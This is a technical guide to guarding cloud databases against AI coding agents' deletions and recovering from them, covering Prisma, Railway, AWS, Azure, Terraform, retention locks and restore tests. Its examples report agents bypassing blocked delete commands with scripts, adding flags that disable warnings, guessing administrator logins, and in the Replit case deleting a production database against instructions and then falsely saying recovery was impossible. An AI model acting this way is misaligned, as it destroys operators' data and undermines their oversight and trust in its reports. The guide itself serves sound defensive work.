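
Madden argues that such wipes are the tool's failure, not the agent's. Prisma was promoting a new version at the time, but Railway's support forum has good evidence for this view. At least four customers there made the same mistake with the shadow database, and at least two of them say they or their team ran the command.

The command that bushmasterhtps (2026) gives in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what its last option does. The dots here stand for two options that name the migrations and the current design:

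```
npx prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url "$DATABASE_URL"
```

`DATABASE_URL` is the usual name for the address of the application's real database. The safe choice for the last option is an empty database created for the purpose, preferably on the developer's own machine.

The same accident happened to bushmasterhtps around May 6, 2026, and Railway's dashboard listed no backups. The team rebuilt the tables and had the application running again within hours, but about nine months of records on staff tasks and productivity were gone. Because new data was already arriving, bushmasterhtps rightly asked Railway to restore a copy alongside the live database instead of overwriting it.

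Railway refused to restore the data, saying it doesn't do so after "user-initiated actions like this", and advised the customer to switch on backups. It also said it wouldn't make any internal snapshots, logs or fragments of the old disk available. Less than two weeks earlier, Railway had recovered the PocketOS database after a deletion that also came from the customer's side. The 48-hour undo doesn't help after a wipe inside the database because the volume itself isn't deleted.

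On May 22, the same command emptied a database belonging to yura250292, who asked for help in *Production Data Loss* (2026). The database had no backup schedule, and its only backup was a manual one made after the accident, when the database was already empty. The customer in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* had no automatic backups because they weren't on Railway's Pro plan.

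The fourth case shows how such a wipe can go unnoticed. After the command, yousefnijim reports in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, all 37 tables still existed with the correct structure, and the team believed that Prisma had dropped and recreated every one. A health check that connects to the server, or even one that counts the tables, would find nothing wrong. Counting the rows in one or two important tables and raising an alarm when the number falls sharply would catch it:

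```
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
```

An alarm like this also gives the operator time to restore the data before the last good snapshot expires.

### What Prisma changed

Since version 6.15, Prisma has refused to run its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person explicitly agrees. On July 17, 2026, eleven days before the Supabase reset, Prisma (2026) announced that it was extending this check to `prisma db push` with the option to accept data loss. That command can delete any data that no longer fits the design of the tables. But Prisma wiped the shadow database without warning the agent, because shadow databases are supposed to be disposable.

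Warnings can fail because the error message often includes the option that switches them off, and an agent trying to get a command to succeed may add that option. Madden links this to a case in which an agent was asked to change one field and dropped 87 tables, because the project's settings file pointed at production.

Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no reset command. It plans a migration by comparing two versions of the schema without connecting to any database, and it won't run the migration unless the database is in exactly the state the migration was planned for. The application can also be set to reject a `DELETE` without a condition. These changes would have prevented the Supabase accident as the developer described it, but they protect only projects that have moved to Prisma 8, which still lacks some features of Prisma 7.

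Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from opening its own connection and running any statement. To address this, Prisma plans a service that would run migrations for the customer, so the agent never needs the database password, and would take a backup immediately before each migration.

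## Keeping deletion and backups beyond the agent's credentials

Prisma's planned service would keep the database password away from the agent. An operator can apply the same idea to the whole cloud account by turning on settings that make the provider refuse deletions and by keeping at least one backup that the agent's credential can't delete. The backup matters more because anyone with enough permissions can turn off most of these settings.

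### Settings that refuse a deletion

Amazon RDS has offered deletion protection since 2018. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) says that no user can delete a protected database through the web console, the command line or the API. Deletion protection is therefore more useful against agents than the console's requirement to type "delete me", which doesn't apply on the command line.

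One command turns deletion protection off without interrupting the service, as AWS explains, and anyone with permission to modify the database can run it:

```
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier courses \
  --no-deletion-protection
```

AWS's virtual machines have a similar setting called termination protection. It is off by default, and anyone with the `ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute` permission can lift it.

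Azure uses the same locks for databases, virtual machines and most other resources. A `CanNotDelete` lock lets people change a resource but not delete it, while a `ReadOnly` lock blocks both. Azure sets no locks by default, according to Steampipe's *Control*, a security check for Azure accounts. If an administrator locks a resource group (a container for related resources), everything in it inherits the lock, including resources added later. Azure blocks deletion of the whole group if any resource in it has a delete lock.

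Only certain roles, mainly Owner and User Access Administrator, can remove an Azure lock. The Contributor role can create and delete resources but can't remove locks, so it's a better choice for an agent than Owner.

Locks can also block routine operations. Microsoft warns that a read-only lock on a resource group stops everyone from starting the virtual machines in it. A delete lock on the resource group where Azure Backup stores its restore points eventually makes backups fail, because the service can keep only 18 restore points and the lock stops it from deleting old ones.

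On Google Cloud, an administrator can place a lien on a project, which blocks its deletion until someone removes the lien. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* lists project deletion as the only action a lien can block, so an agent could still delete every database and bucket inside. This limits the value of liens, because a deleted project already has a 30-day grace period, while some of the resources inside it have none of their own.

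Terraform has a setting called `prevent_destroy`, which the operator adds to a resource's configuration:

```
lifecycle {
  prevent_destroy = true
}
```

Terraform then rejects any plan that would destroy the resource. HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* shows a destroy command for a virtual machine failing with the error "Instance cannot be destroyed". The setting also blocks accidental replacements, such as replacing a database with a blank one, which the Ministry of Justice warns about.

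An agent needs no cloud permission to remove Terraform's `prevent_destroy` rule, because it can edit the file that contains it. It could also easily remove the rule by accident while tidying up code that looks unused. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform doesn't record the rule in its state file, so removing a resource's entire configuration also removes the rule, and the next apply destroys the resource. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Prevent_destroy with apply*, nurhun asked how to protect critical resources from destruction by any means, and the reply was that only a policy outside Terraform can do so.

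| Setting | Enforced by | Default | What lifts it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion protection | AWS | On in the console, off in Terraform | `rds:ModifyDBInstance` | SQL statements |
| Azure resource lock | Azure's control plane | Off | `Microsoft.Authorization/locks/*` | Data-plane requests |
| Google Cloud lien | Google Cloud | Off, except on some projects that share service accounts (logins for programs) | `resourcemanager.projects.updateLiens` | Resources inside the project |
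| `prevent_destroy` | Terraform | Off | Editing the Terraform files | Requests made outside Terraform |

Deletion protection may not prevent deletion after an unpaid bill or a cancelled subscription either. Alibaba Cloud's *Enable or disable the release protection feature* says the feature doesn't stop the company from automatically releasing a database when payment is more than 15 days late. An Azure lock doesn't block cancellation of the whole subscription, though Azure then deactivates the resources and waits before deleting them.

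### Why denying the delete call is not enough

Suppose an agent has full control of RDS, and the production database has deletion protection. The agent can turn the protection off and then delete the database, so the operator attaches a policy that forbids the second step:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "rds:*", "Resource": "*" },
    { "Effect": "Deny", "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance", "Resource": "*" }
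  ]
}
```

On AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission, so the agent can no longer delete the database itself. But it can still do a lot of damage:

- It can turn off deletion protection. The database then stays up until a deployment script with broader permissions runs a destroy command, which now succeeds.
- It can set the backup retention period to 0, which deletes the existing automated backups.
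- It can change the database administrator's password, log in with the new one and drop every table.
- It can delete manual snapshots. It can also delete the automated backups of databases that no longer exist, which takes a separate command, as AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* explains.

A safer policy also denies the requests that change settings or remove backups:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
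  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "rds:*", "Resource": "*" },
    { "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["rds:Delete*", "rds:ModifyDBInstance",
                 "rds:ModifyDBCluster", "iam:*"],
      "Resource": "*" }
  ]
}
```

The `ModifyDBCluster` line is for Aurora, AWS's own database engine, where deletion protection applies to a whole cluster of servers. The last entry covers AWS's permission system. Without it, an agent with access to that system could rewrite its own policy. The operator should also check whether the agent can switch to a role with more permissions.

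This policy is inconvenient because the agent can't enlarge a disk or move the database to a bigger server. A person has to make those changes, or the agent can write them as code for a separate identity to apply after review. Rootly's interview with Grigorev mentions Atlantis, a tool teams can use to route every production change through such a process. Grigorev considers it excessive for one person.

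A company with several AWS accounts can put the denials in a service control policy set for the whole organisation. They then apply even to administrators of the production account, as long as the agent can't reach the account that manages the organisation.

A policy attached to one identity doesn't restrict any others. If an agent finds a stronger credential on the same machine, as one did at PocketOS, it gets that credential's permissions. Still, a policy enforced by the provider is much harder to get around than a filter on the agent's commands. Grigorev recalls a social media post in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex was blocked from running a delete command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. A cloud policy would have blocked the script too.

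An operator can also set up an alert for when deletion protection is turned off. Elastic provides a ready-made rule for this, *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled*, which searches recent account activity. The alert probably won't arrive in time if the agent deletes the database seconds later, but it can reveal a database that an agent has unprotected and left running.

### Copies in another account or with another provider

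A full administrator credential can defeat most of these settings, so the operator also needs an independent copy.

The easiest improvement is to keep some backups outside Terraform's control. A script can export the database every night to a bucket that isn't in the state file, so `terraform destroy` won't delete the exports. An agent with the same cloud credentials could still delete them with another command.

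A backup in a separate account or project is much safer because the production credential can't delete it unless someone has granted that credential access. If a script in the production account uploads the copies, it should have permission to add files but not to delete them, and the receiving bucket should have versioning on so that a bad upload can't erase a good copy.

AWS sells a packaged version of this for AWS Backup, its service for managing backups from many AWS products, which stores backups in containers called vaults. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a vault that keeps second copies of backups for at least seven days, during which nobody can delete them. The owner can share the vault with another account, which can then restore directly from it. The other account has 12 hours to accept the invitation, so it's best to set up sharing before an accident.

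AWS now lets customers encrypt this vault with a key they manage themselves. An agent that can delete that key could make the backups unreadable despite the separation. The key should belong to AWS or be in an account the agent can't reach.

The other option is a dump stored with a different provider. This protects against problems with the whole account, including a billing dispute or a stolen administrator login. Restoring is slower, because someone has to set up a new server, transfer the file and load it. The dump is also only as recent as the last export, so it should only supplement point-in-time recovery.

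### Retention locks

A retention lock lets an operator keep a copy in the production account and still stop an administrator from deleting it. AWS offers locks for files in S3 (Object Lock) and for vaults in AWS Backup, each with two modes.

Overriding a lock in governance mode requires `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` for S3 and `backup:DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration` for a vault, according to AWS. An agent with full administrator rights has both permissions. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* says the S3 console sends the override automatically, so someone with the S3 permission can delete a locked file there without noticing the lock.

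In Object Lock's compliance mode, nobody, including the root user, can delete the locked copy before its retention date. The lock applies to individual versions of a file, so a plain delete still adds a delete marker, but an agent that tries to delete the locked version itself gets an "Access Denied" error.

A fixed retention period in S3 starts when the file is uploaded. A 30-day lock protects a dump for as long as anyone is likely to need it, but a customer's photo with the same lock loses its protection after 30 days, even if the website still uses it. For live files, S3 has an event hold, which keeps a file locked until someone releases the hold and for a set period afterward.

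This command locks a vault in compliance mode:

```
aws backup put-backup-vault-lock-configuration \
  --backup-vault-name course-backups --changeable-for-days 3 \
  --min-retention-days 7 --max-retention-days 30
```

The lock can be removed during the first three days, the shortest grace time AWS allows, and becomes permanent after that. If the operator leaves out `--changeable-for-days`, AWS creates a governance lock instead. `describe-backup-vault` shows `"Locked": true` in both modes, so the operator should also check that `LockDate` is present and has passed.

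A lock protects existing backups but can't guarantee that new ones are made. In this example, if an agent changed the backup schedule to keep each copy for only one day, every new backup would fail because the vault requires at least seven. The old copies would be safe until they expired, but they would get more out of date each day.

### What each copy survives and costs

| Copy | One mistaken delete command | Administrator credential for the production account | Closure of the production account | Main costs |
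|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual snapshot or export in the same account | Survives | Can be deleted | Lost after 90 days | Storage |
| Governance lock in the same account | Survives | Can be deleted | Lost after 90 days | Storage |
| Compliance lock in the same account | Survives | Survives | Lost after 90 days | Storage until the lock expires; no early erasure |
| Copy in a separate account | Survives | Survives | Survives | A second set of storage, copying time and another account to run |
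| Dump with another provider | Survives | Survives | Survives | Storage, transfer charges and the slowest restore |

The last two rows assume that the agent has no login for the other account or provider. The 90 days are the period in which a customer can reopen a closed AWS account. After that, AWS deletes the contents of the account's backup vaults, even locked ones.

AWS doesn't charge extra for a vault lock, but a mistake in the retention period can be expensive. Suppose a company exports a 100 GB dump every night and locks each one for 30 days. At $0.02 per GB per month, Google Cloud's 2024 list price:

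storage cost = 100 GB × 30 dumps × $0.02 = $60 a month

If someone mistakenly sets retention to 365 days instead of 30, the bill grows to $730 a month after a year. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the extra dumps early. AWS also warns that a backup whose retention is set to "Always" will stay in a compliance-locked vault forever.

Locked copies can also conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. If a customer asks for this on 1 March, the operator can delete their record from the live database that day, but nightly dumps with a 30-day compliance lock will contain it until the end of the month. If the operator restores one of those dumps, the customer's data comes back. The operator should keep a list of erasure requests outside the database and repeat the deletions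 after every restore.

A lock of a few weeks is easier to justify than one of several years, unless another law requires the company to keep the records. An operator with sensitive data should get legal advice before using compliance mode. If each customer's files are stored separately, governance mode may be a good compromise, because the company can give the override permission to the person who handles erasure requests without giving it to the agent.

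### Testing a copy

A backup can be broken for years without anyone noticing. In October 2026, an AI agent deleted a finished television season. The programme director blamed a failed backup system, according to Tom's Hardware, and the team had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, attributed the loss to "the human factor".

The only reliable test is to restore the copy on a schedule:

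1. Restore the latest copy to a new server, with a name that nobody could confuse with production.
2. Run a query that fails if the data is missing or out of date.
3. Record the time of the newest data and how long the restore took.
4. Stop or delete the test server.

The query needs some thought. `SELECT count(*) FROM orders` runs without an error on an empty table and returns 0, so a script that only checks for errors would pass it. For a shop with more than 100,000 orders and new ones every day, this PostgreSQL query is stricter:

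```
SELECT 1 / CASE
  WHEN count(*) > 100000
   AND max(created_at) > now() - interval '24 hours'
  THEN 1 ELSE 0 END
FROM orders;
```

If the table has too few rows or no recent orders, the query divides by zero and the test fails. If the backup runs at 2 a.m. and the test at 3 a.m., everything in yesterday's backup would be at least 25 hours old, so the test would also fail if last night's backup didn't run.

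Neither condition would catch an `UPDATE` that set every price to zero. A second query could compare the total value of last month's orders with a saved figure.

The newest order in the restored copy gives only a rough recovery point, because a gap after it could mean either lost data or a quiet night. A small job that writes the current time to its own table every minute gives a more precise one. If the last entry in the restored copy is 01:59, that's the recovery point.

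To estimate recovery time, the operator should time the whole restore until the test query passes, then add realistic allowances for noticing the damage and reconnecting the applications. It's also worth occasionally testing the independent copy, using the account and login that would still be available if the production account were lost.

### The safeguards at DataTalks.Club

Grigorev began adding safeguards while waiting for AWS to recover the DataTalks.Club database. He enabled deletion protection in AWS and Terraform, created backups outside Terraform, and moved the state file from his computer to S3. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. They can still help him prepare a plan, but he reviews it and runs every command himself.

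Either kind of deletion protection would probably have saved the database that night. With `prevent_destroy`, Terraform would have rejected the entire plan, as long as the database was still in the configuration. The AWS setting alone would have protected only the database, so Terraform could still have removed the load balancers and application servers.

Grigorev acknowledges that someone can still remove these protections from the command line, but he values them because they make deletion harder and prevent accidents. That's reasonable for a person, who is likely to stop and think when a deletion fails. An agent may treat the failure as an obstacle to finishing its task, so the protection is much weaker if the agent has permission to remove it.

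The most useful addition is the nightly restore. An hour after the 2 a.m. backup, a scheduled job creates a new database from it. A second job runs `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM email` to check that the database works. The job then stops the new database, so that Grigorev pays only for its storage, and deletes the previous night's.

This tests the backup every day and gives him a copy he can start quickly if production fails. The copy is missing an hour and a half of changes when it becomes ready at about 3:30 a.m., and that gap grows to about 25 and a half hours just before the next copy is ready.

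The check may miss an emptied table. If an agent empties the table at 11 p.m., the 2 a.m. backup will contain an empty table, and the query will return 0 without an error. Grigorev doesn't say whether his job checks the count. If it doesn't, the job will delete the previous night's good copy. Comparing the count with the previous night's would fix this.

He also exports the latest backup to S3 every night as files that don't depend on the database or Terraform. The bucket has versioning, so a plain delete wouldn't destroy them. A script can turn the files back into a database on his own computer, where he experiments with the real data. Those local databases are outside AWS and could serve as a last resort, but they also put students' work on another machine that needs protecting.

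AI Shipping Labs now has its own Terraform project, so a destroy command for one site shouldn't affect the other. But Grigorev kept both sites in the same AWS account because he didn't want the extra work of running two accounts. He told Rootly that he would use separate accounts for development and production if he had a team for each service.

The resulting setup protects well against a repeat of the same accident, but less well against an agent with a full administrator credential, which could turn off deletion protection, remove the restored database and delete every version of the exported files. Copying the nightly export to a second account or putting a short compliance lock on it would remove most of that risk, and would cost little because his database is small.

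### Checking whether an account is ready for an agent

Some of these checks can run automatically. For example, AWS's *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled* describes a rule that flags unprotected databases whenever their settings change, although it can wrongly flag servers in a cluster. The best way to test permissions is to use the agent's own credential on a disposable database, because it's easy to miss something when reading a policy.

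The rows on the independent copy and the restore test matter most. An account that passes both can recover from a failure in any other row, though it may lose recent changes.

| Question | How to check | Ready if |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider refuse to delete production? | Look at the protection setting or lock on each database, disk and server that matters | Protection is on wherever the provider offers it |
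| Can the agent lift the protection? | Use its credential to turn protection off on a test database | The provider denies the request |
| Can the agent delete backups or shorten their retention? | Use its credential to delete a test snapshot and change a test database's retention period | The provider denies both requests |
| Is there an independent copy? | Find a recent copy in another account, with another provider or under a compliance lock whose grace time has passed | The copy exists and the agent has no credential that can delete it |
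| Does the copy work? | Read the record of the last restore test | It passed within the past month, with an acceptable recovery point and recovery time |
| Can the agent find a stronger credential? | Search its machine and project files for keys, tokens and saved logins | None of them can change production or its backups |

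## Carrying out a recovery after an agent's deletion

When an operator discovers a deletion, the agent may still be running and the surviving copies may be close to expiring. The first steps of a recovery therefore prevent further loss, and restoring the data comes late in the list:

1. Stop the agent and revoke its credential, so that it can't delete more or try to repair the damage.
2. Stop new writes and automatic clean-up, which can overwrite or expire the data the operator needs.
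3. Read the provider's audit log to find out what the agent deleted and when.
4. Note when each grace period ends, and undo any deletion that has one.
5. Look for copies in every account and region, because the missing database may have a snapshot somewhere unexpected.
6. Open an urgent support case asking for provider-held copies, which may also be about to expire.
7. Restore beside the damaged system, so that a bad restore destroys nothing.
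8. Check the restored data before anyone relies on it.
9. Reconnect the applications.

If there is no grace period and no obvious backup, it's better to open a support case immediately and search for copies while waiting for a reply.

### Stopping the agent and the clean-up jobs

The operator should end the agent's process instead of asking it to stop, and save its session log, which may list every command it ran. On AWS, this command then disables the agent's access key:

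```
aws iam update-access-key --user-name deploy-agent \
  --access-key-id KEY_ID --status Inactive
```

Disabling a key is safer than deleting it, because the operator can re-enable it if a production service turns out to use it. If the agent was using an AWS role, its temporary credentials keep working until they expire, unless an administrator revokes the role's active sessions.

The operator should also replace any other credential the agent could have read. In one task that Kaya and colleagues set, the agent's login lacked the permission the task required, and in 127 of 288 trials the agent tried to log in under an administrator name it had guessed. The databases rejected every attempt but would have accepted a real password.

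Changing a database password doesn't close connections that are already open. On PostgreSQL, these two statements block new logins and end the current ones:

```
ALTER ROLE agent NOLOGIN;
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE usename = 'agent';
```

If the agent shares a login with the application, this takes the application offline too. That is usually acceptable if the database is damaged, because new writes can destroy data that could still be recovered. PostgreSQL keeps deleted rows on disk until a background process clears them and new data takes their place. In a Railway support thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, every backup contained an already empty database. Railway rebuilt the records of nine dental practices from deleted data that was still on the disk, although it couldn't recover some photo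 galleries and opening hours. Taking a snapshot of the damaged disk straight away preserves any deleted data still on it.

Clean-up jobs include bucket lifecycle rules and scripts that delete old backups. Ordinary backup schedules also delete old backups. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, according to Railway's *Postgres backups restores*, so a customer with only that schedule loses the last good copy within six days of the damage, while the schedule keeps backing up the damaged database. If the operator can't pause the schedule, they can save the good backup by restoring it to a separate server or exporting it to a file. On RDS, copying an automated snapshot creates a manual one, which doesn't expire.

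### Listing the damage and the deadlines

An audit log is the provider's own record of requests, with the time of each and the credential behind it. AWS's is called CloudTrail, and this command lists what one access key has done:

```
aws cloudtrail lookup-events --region eu-west-1 \
  --lookup-attributes AttributeKey=AccessKeyId,AttributeValue=KEY_ID
```

AWS CloudTrail's event history covers one region and the past 90 days, so the operator has to repeat the search in each region. Searching only for deletions would miss changes that will delete data later. In one of Kaya and colleagues' trials, an agent that was short of disk space cut the time Kafka keeps an audit log from seven days to four. If an operator had repaired everything else, Kafka would still have deleted audit records three days early.

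Audit logs usually leave out SQL statements and deletions of individual files unless someone has turned on extra logging. To find damage inside a database, the operator can check the database's own log or the commands in the agent's session log, then compare the live tables with a restored copy.

A grace period ends at a fixed time, but a point-in-time recovery window moves forward continuously. Replit's *Data recovery* offers windows from six hours to seven days on every plan, and 28 days on some. Suppose the window is six hours, an agent empties a table at 09:00 and someone notices at 14:00. The last good moment, 08:59, leaves the window at 14:59:

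time left = 08:59 + 6 hours − 14:00 = 59 minutes

The operator should first restore the resource with the earliest recovery deadline, even if other resources are more important, as long as restoring it takes only a minute.

### Finding copies and asking for the provider's

The RDS console shows one region at a time, so a snapshot in another region is easy to overlook. This script lists the snapshots and automated backups in every region that the account uses:

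```
for r in $(aws ec2 describe-regions \
    --query 'Regions[].RegionName' --output text); do
  echo "$r"
  aws rds describe-db-snapshots --region "$r" --output text \
    --query 'DBSnapshots[].[DBSnapshotIdentifier,SnapshotCreateTime]'
  aws rds describe-db-instance-automated-backups --region "$r" \
    --output text --query \
    'DBInstanceAutomatedBackups[].[DBInstanceIdentifier,Status]'
done
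```

Someone should run it in each of the company's accounts. Copies can also exist outside the backup system, for example in a reporting database, an export on a laptop, or a staging database that a developer recently filled with production data.

If none of these is recent enough, the last resort is a copy held by the provider. The customer should open a support case with the account, region, resource ID and time of deletion, and ask whether any internal snapshot or leftover data exists, whether the provider can stop it from expiring, and whether the provider can restore it as a separate copy.

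AWS replies faster to customers who pay more. Its cheapest paid plan, Business Support+, starts at $29 a month, and AWS aims to reply within 30 minutes when a business-critical system is down. Enterprise Support starts at $5,000 a month and lowers the target to 15 minutes. Both targets cover only the first reply. AWS answered Grigorev within 40 minutes, but recovering the DataTalks.Club snapshot took most of a day.

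Providers keep these copies to recover from their own disasters, so relying on one is risky. Recovery is especially unlikely for files in Google Cloud Storage, because Google's normal deletion process for that service destroys the encryption keys.

Customers of the same company can also get different answers. In docrocket-mad's thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, someone replied that Railway could do nothing for a customer without backups. The customer then asked Railway's engineers to look at the case, citing the company's account of recovering PocketOS's data from internal copies. Asking again with specific evidence is reasonable, since the first reply may come from someone who doesn't know what the engineers can recover.

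The rest of the recovery can continue during the wait. Grigorev created an empty database ready for the restore. Afterwards he had to delete the empty one without confusing it with the restored database, which is a good reason to give temporary servers obvious names.

### Restoring, checking and reconnecting

Restoring to a new server keeps the damaged one available for comparison, along with any data written since the deletion. Some services, such as Replit, don't offer this choice. Replit's point-in-time recovery replaces the live data, and afterwards the customer can only go back to an earlier moment. Restoring one of Replit's daily backups also replaces the live data, and only Replit's support staff can bring the replaced data back. A customer should therefore export the current database to a file before starting either kind of restore.

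CloudTrail records events in UTC, while Replit's restore form uses the customer's local time. In summer, London is an hour ahead of UTC, so an operator there who copies 14:31 from a UTC log into the form restores the database to 13:31 UTC. That loses an extra hour of orders, and the customer can't then restore to a later time to get them back.

The operator should restore to the point just before the agent's first destructive command, which may have come well before the one that somebody noticed. A server can start normally even when data is missing, so the operator should then run the same test query as in a scheduled restore test, look at the newest rows, and check for accounts or settings that the agent changed. The dental customer's restores kept producing empty volumes, even though earlier replies from Railway had implied that the backups contained the data.

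Once the restored data passes its checks, the operator gives the new database a new password and connects one application before the rest. The operator must turn backups on again if the restore left them off, and can resume the clean-up jobs after confirming that nobody needs the old copies. Staff should keep the damaged server until they have recovered everything they need from it. The agent should get access back last, with a narrower credential.

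### Why the agent's account is a poor guide

Asking the agent what happened and whether the data can be recovered takes seconds, but relying on its answer is risky. In July 2025, a user nearly lost a database because of such an answer.

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was building an app on Replit. Replit's AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission. On July 18, he posted that it had deleted the app's production database.

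SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports the loss of 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. After getting empty results from the database, the agent ran a command that pushes a new table structure to the database, which wiped the data. It later wrote that it had "panicked". The agent could reach live data because Replit used a single database for both development and the published app, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

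The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. On July 19, Lemkin wrote that the agent was wrong and "the rollback did work" (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data*, 2025).

The correct answer, that a rollback also reverts database changes, was in Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes in *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. But the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, according to SaaStr, so it may have guessed.

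Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, says it records every change to a database and typically keeps the history for up to seven days. When a user picks a checkpoint to roll back to, Replit requests a copy of the database as it stood at that moment. A command that empties the current tables doesn't erase this history, which would explain why the data survived. If Lemkin had believed the agent for another week or so, the history could have expired.

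Some news reports repeated the agent's claim. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* said that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost, and Analytics India Magazine reported that nobody could reverse the operation. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge the agent's statement if it happened again.

The rollback also discarded everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. In its account, SaaStr doesn't say how much of Lemkin's later work was lost. The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for an app built so quickly, and an app with few users would have had few records from after the checkpoint to lose.

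Replit responded by giving the agent access to its documentation and separating development and production databases, so the checkpoint rollback no longer affects production data. As of December 2026, someone in Lemkin's position would instead use point-in-time recovery, which Replit turns on by default with a seven-day window.

Agents that caused damage more often left no report than a wrong one. Kaya and colleagues' agents caused damage in 739 trials and left no usable account of it in 149 (20%). In 123 of those 149 trials, the agent wrote no final report, nearly always because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. Of the 616 reports that agents did write, at least 26 missed or denied the damaging change.

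These are minimum figures, since the researchers reread only the reports their scoring program had flagged. The models were small, and a stronger one might report more reliably. Claude gave an accurate answer when Grigorev asked where his database was. But an operator has to check the audit log to know whether an agent's account is accurate, and then has little need for the account. The commands in the session log are more useful than the agent's summary, because the tool records them as they run.

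### Returning to the old state without losing later work

Restoring even a perfect backup can destroy data if people have kept using the damaged system. Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem in November 2026, as part of a scheme that sorts agents' actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible.

The researchers set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to restore it and no outside witnesses. An operator can meet all three and still erase a colleague's later edits. The researchers treat protecting later work as a separate test that a recovery has to pass.

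In their file experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some runs another person then edited it too. The researchers tried to remove the agent's edit in three ways. The results were the same for all four test files:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the two sets of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original text restored | Original text restored | Original text restored |
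| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit lost | File left as it is, for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit lost | File left as it is, for a person to decide | File left as it is, for a person to decide |

They found the same problem in SQLite. An agent created a table, and someone then added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to its exact original state but also deleted the new row. To undo an agent's mistaken update, they saved the old value and wrote it back only if the row still contained what the agent had put there. This repaired the row even when other rows had changed since. If someone had changed the same row, the command left the newer value in place.

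An instruction to undo the latest Git commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's commit instead of the agent's, because the colleague had committed after the agent. An operator should therefore identify the agent's change by its ID or time rather than assume it is the latest.

The experiment used tiny files and databases and made changes one after another, whereas a busy shop takes orders during the restore. Stopping writes before the restore makes a real recovery more like the experiment.

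The study also gives reasons to test an undo before relying on it. The researchers labelled Git's commit command as exactly restorable, but the documented undo failed to restore an unfinished merge. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI model, agreed with 75, and rated the action harder to undo in 67 cases.

### Merging a restored table with newer orders

Suppose a shop has orders 101 to 104 in its database at 14:31. At 14:32, an agent clearing out test data deletes orders 101 to 103 by mistake. Nobody notices until 15:10. By then, the customer with order 104 has changed the delivery address, and two new orders have arrived.

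The operator closes the shop, restores the database to 14:31 on a separate server, and copies the old table into the live database under the name `orders_restored`:

| Order | Restored copy, 14:31 | Live table, 15:10 | Merged table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 lamps | Missing | 2 lamps |
| 102 | 1 chair | Missing | 1 chair |
| 103 | 1 desk | Missing | 1 desk |
| 104 | 1 rug, to Leeds | 1 rug, to York | 1 rug, to York |
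| 105 | Not yet placed | 1 lamp | 1 lamp |
| 106 | Not yet placed | 1 chair | 1 chair |

On PostgreSQL, one statement adds the missing orders and leaves the others alone:

```
INSERT INTO orders
SELECT * FROM orders_restored
ON CONFLICT (id) DO NOTHING;
```

The result should contain six orders, three live and three recovered. If the operator had replaced the live table with the restored copy, the shop would have lost two orders and sent a rug to the wrong city.

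The merge can't settle whether order 106 is a repeat of order 102. The same customer may have seen that the chair had vanished from the account and ordered it again. The database can't show whether this happened, so someone should ask the customer before the shop sends two chairs. This is the kind of outside effect that Waghmare and Sufi's third requirement rules out.

Running totals need recalculating. If the shop had 50 lamps in stock at 14:31 and then sold one in order 105, a restored stock table would show 50 instead of the correct 49.

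If the agent overwrote values instead of deleting rows, the statement above would change nothing, because every order still exists. Suppose it set all prices to zero. The operator can then use the conditional method that worked in the SQLite experiment:

```
UPDATE orders AS o
SET price = r.price
FROM orders_restored AS r
WHERE o.id = r.id AND o.price = 0;
```

Prices that staff have already corrected by hand stay as they are.

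A table that the agent dropped and recreated is harder to merge because its numbering starts again at 1. The first new order has the same number as the shop's oldest one, and the `INSERT` statement would silently skip the old order. Before merging, the operator has to give the new orders unused numbers and make the same change in payments, deliveries and anything else that refers to them. Customers may have the new orders' original numbers in their confirmation emails, so the shop should keep a list that matches each original number to its replacement. The operator also has to set the database's counter past the highest number in use before the shop reopens.

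It's safest to run the merge inside a transaction, count the rows and inspect a few orders, and commit only if they look right.

### Undo features in agent tools

Many coding agents have an undo or rollback button, but it usually restores only the agent's session or the files in a project folder. It can bring back a deleted Terraform file, but not a database that Terraform destroyed. Lemkin's rollback worked on a database because Replit provided both the agent and the database.

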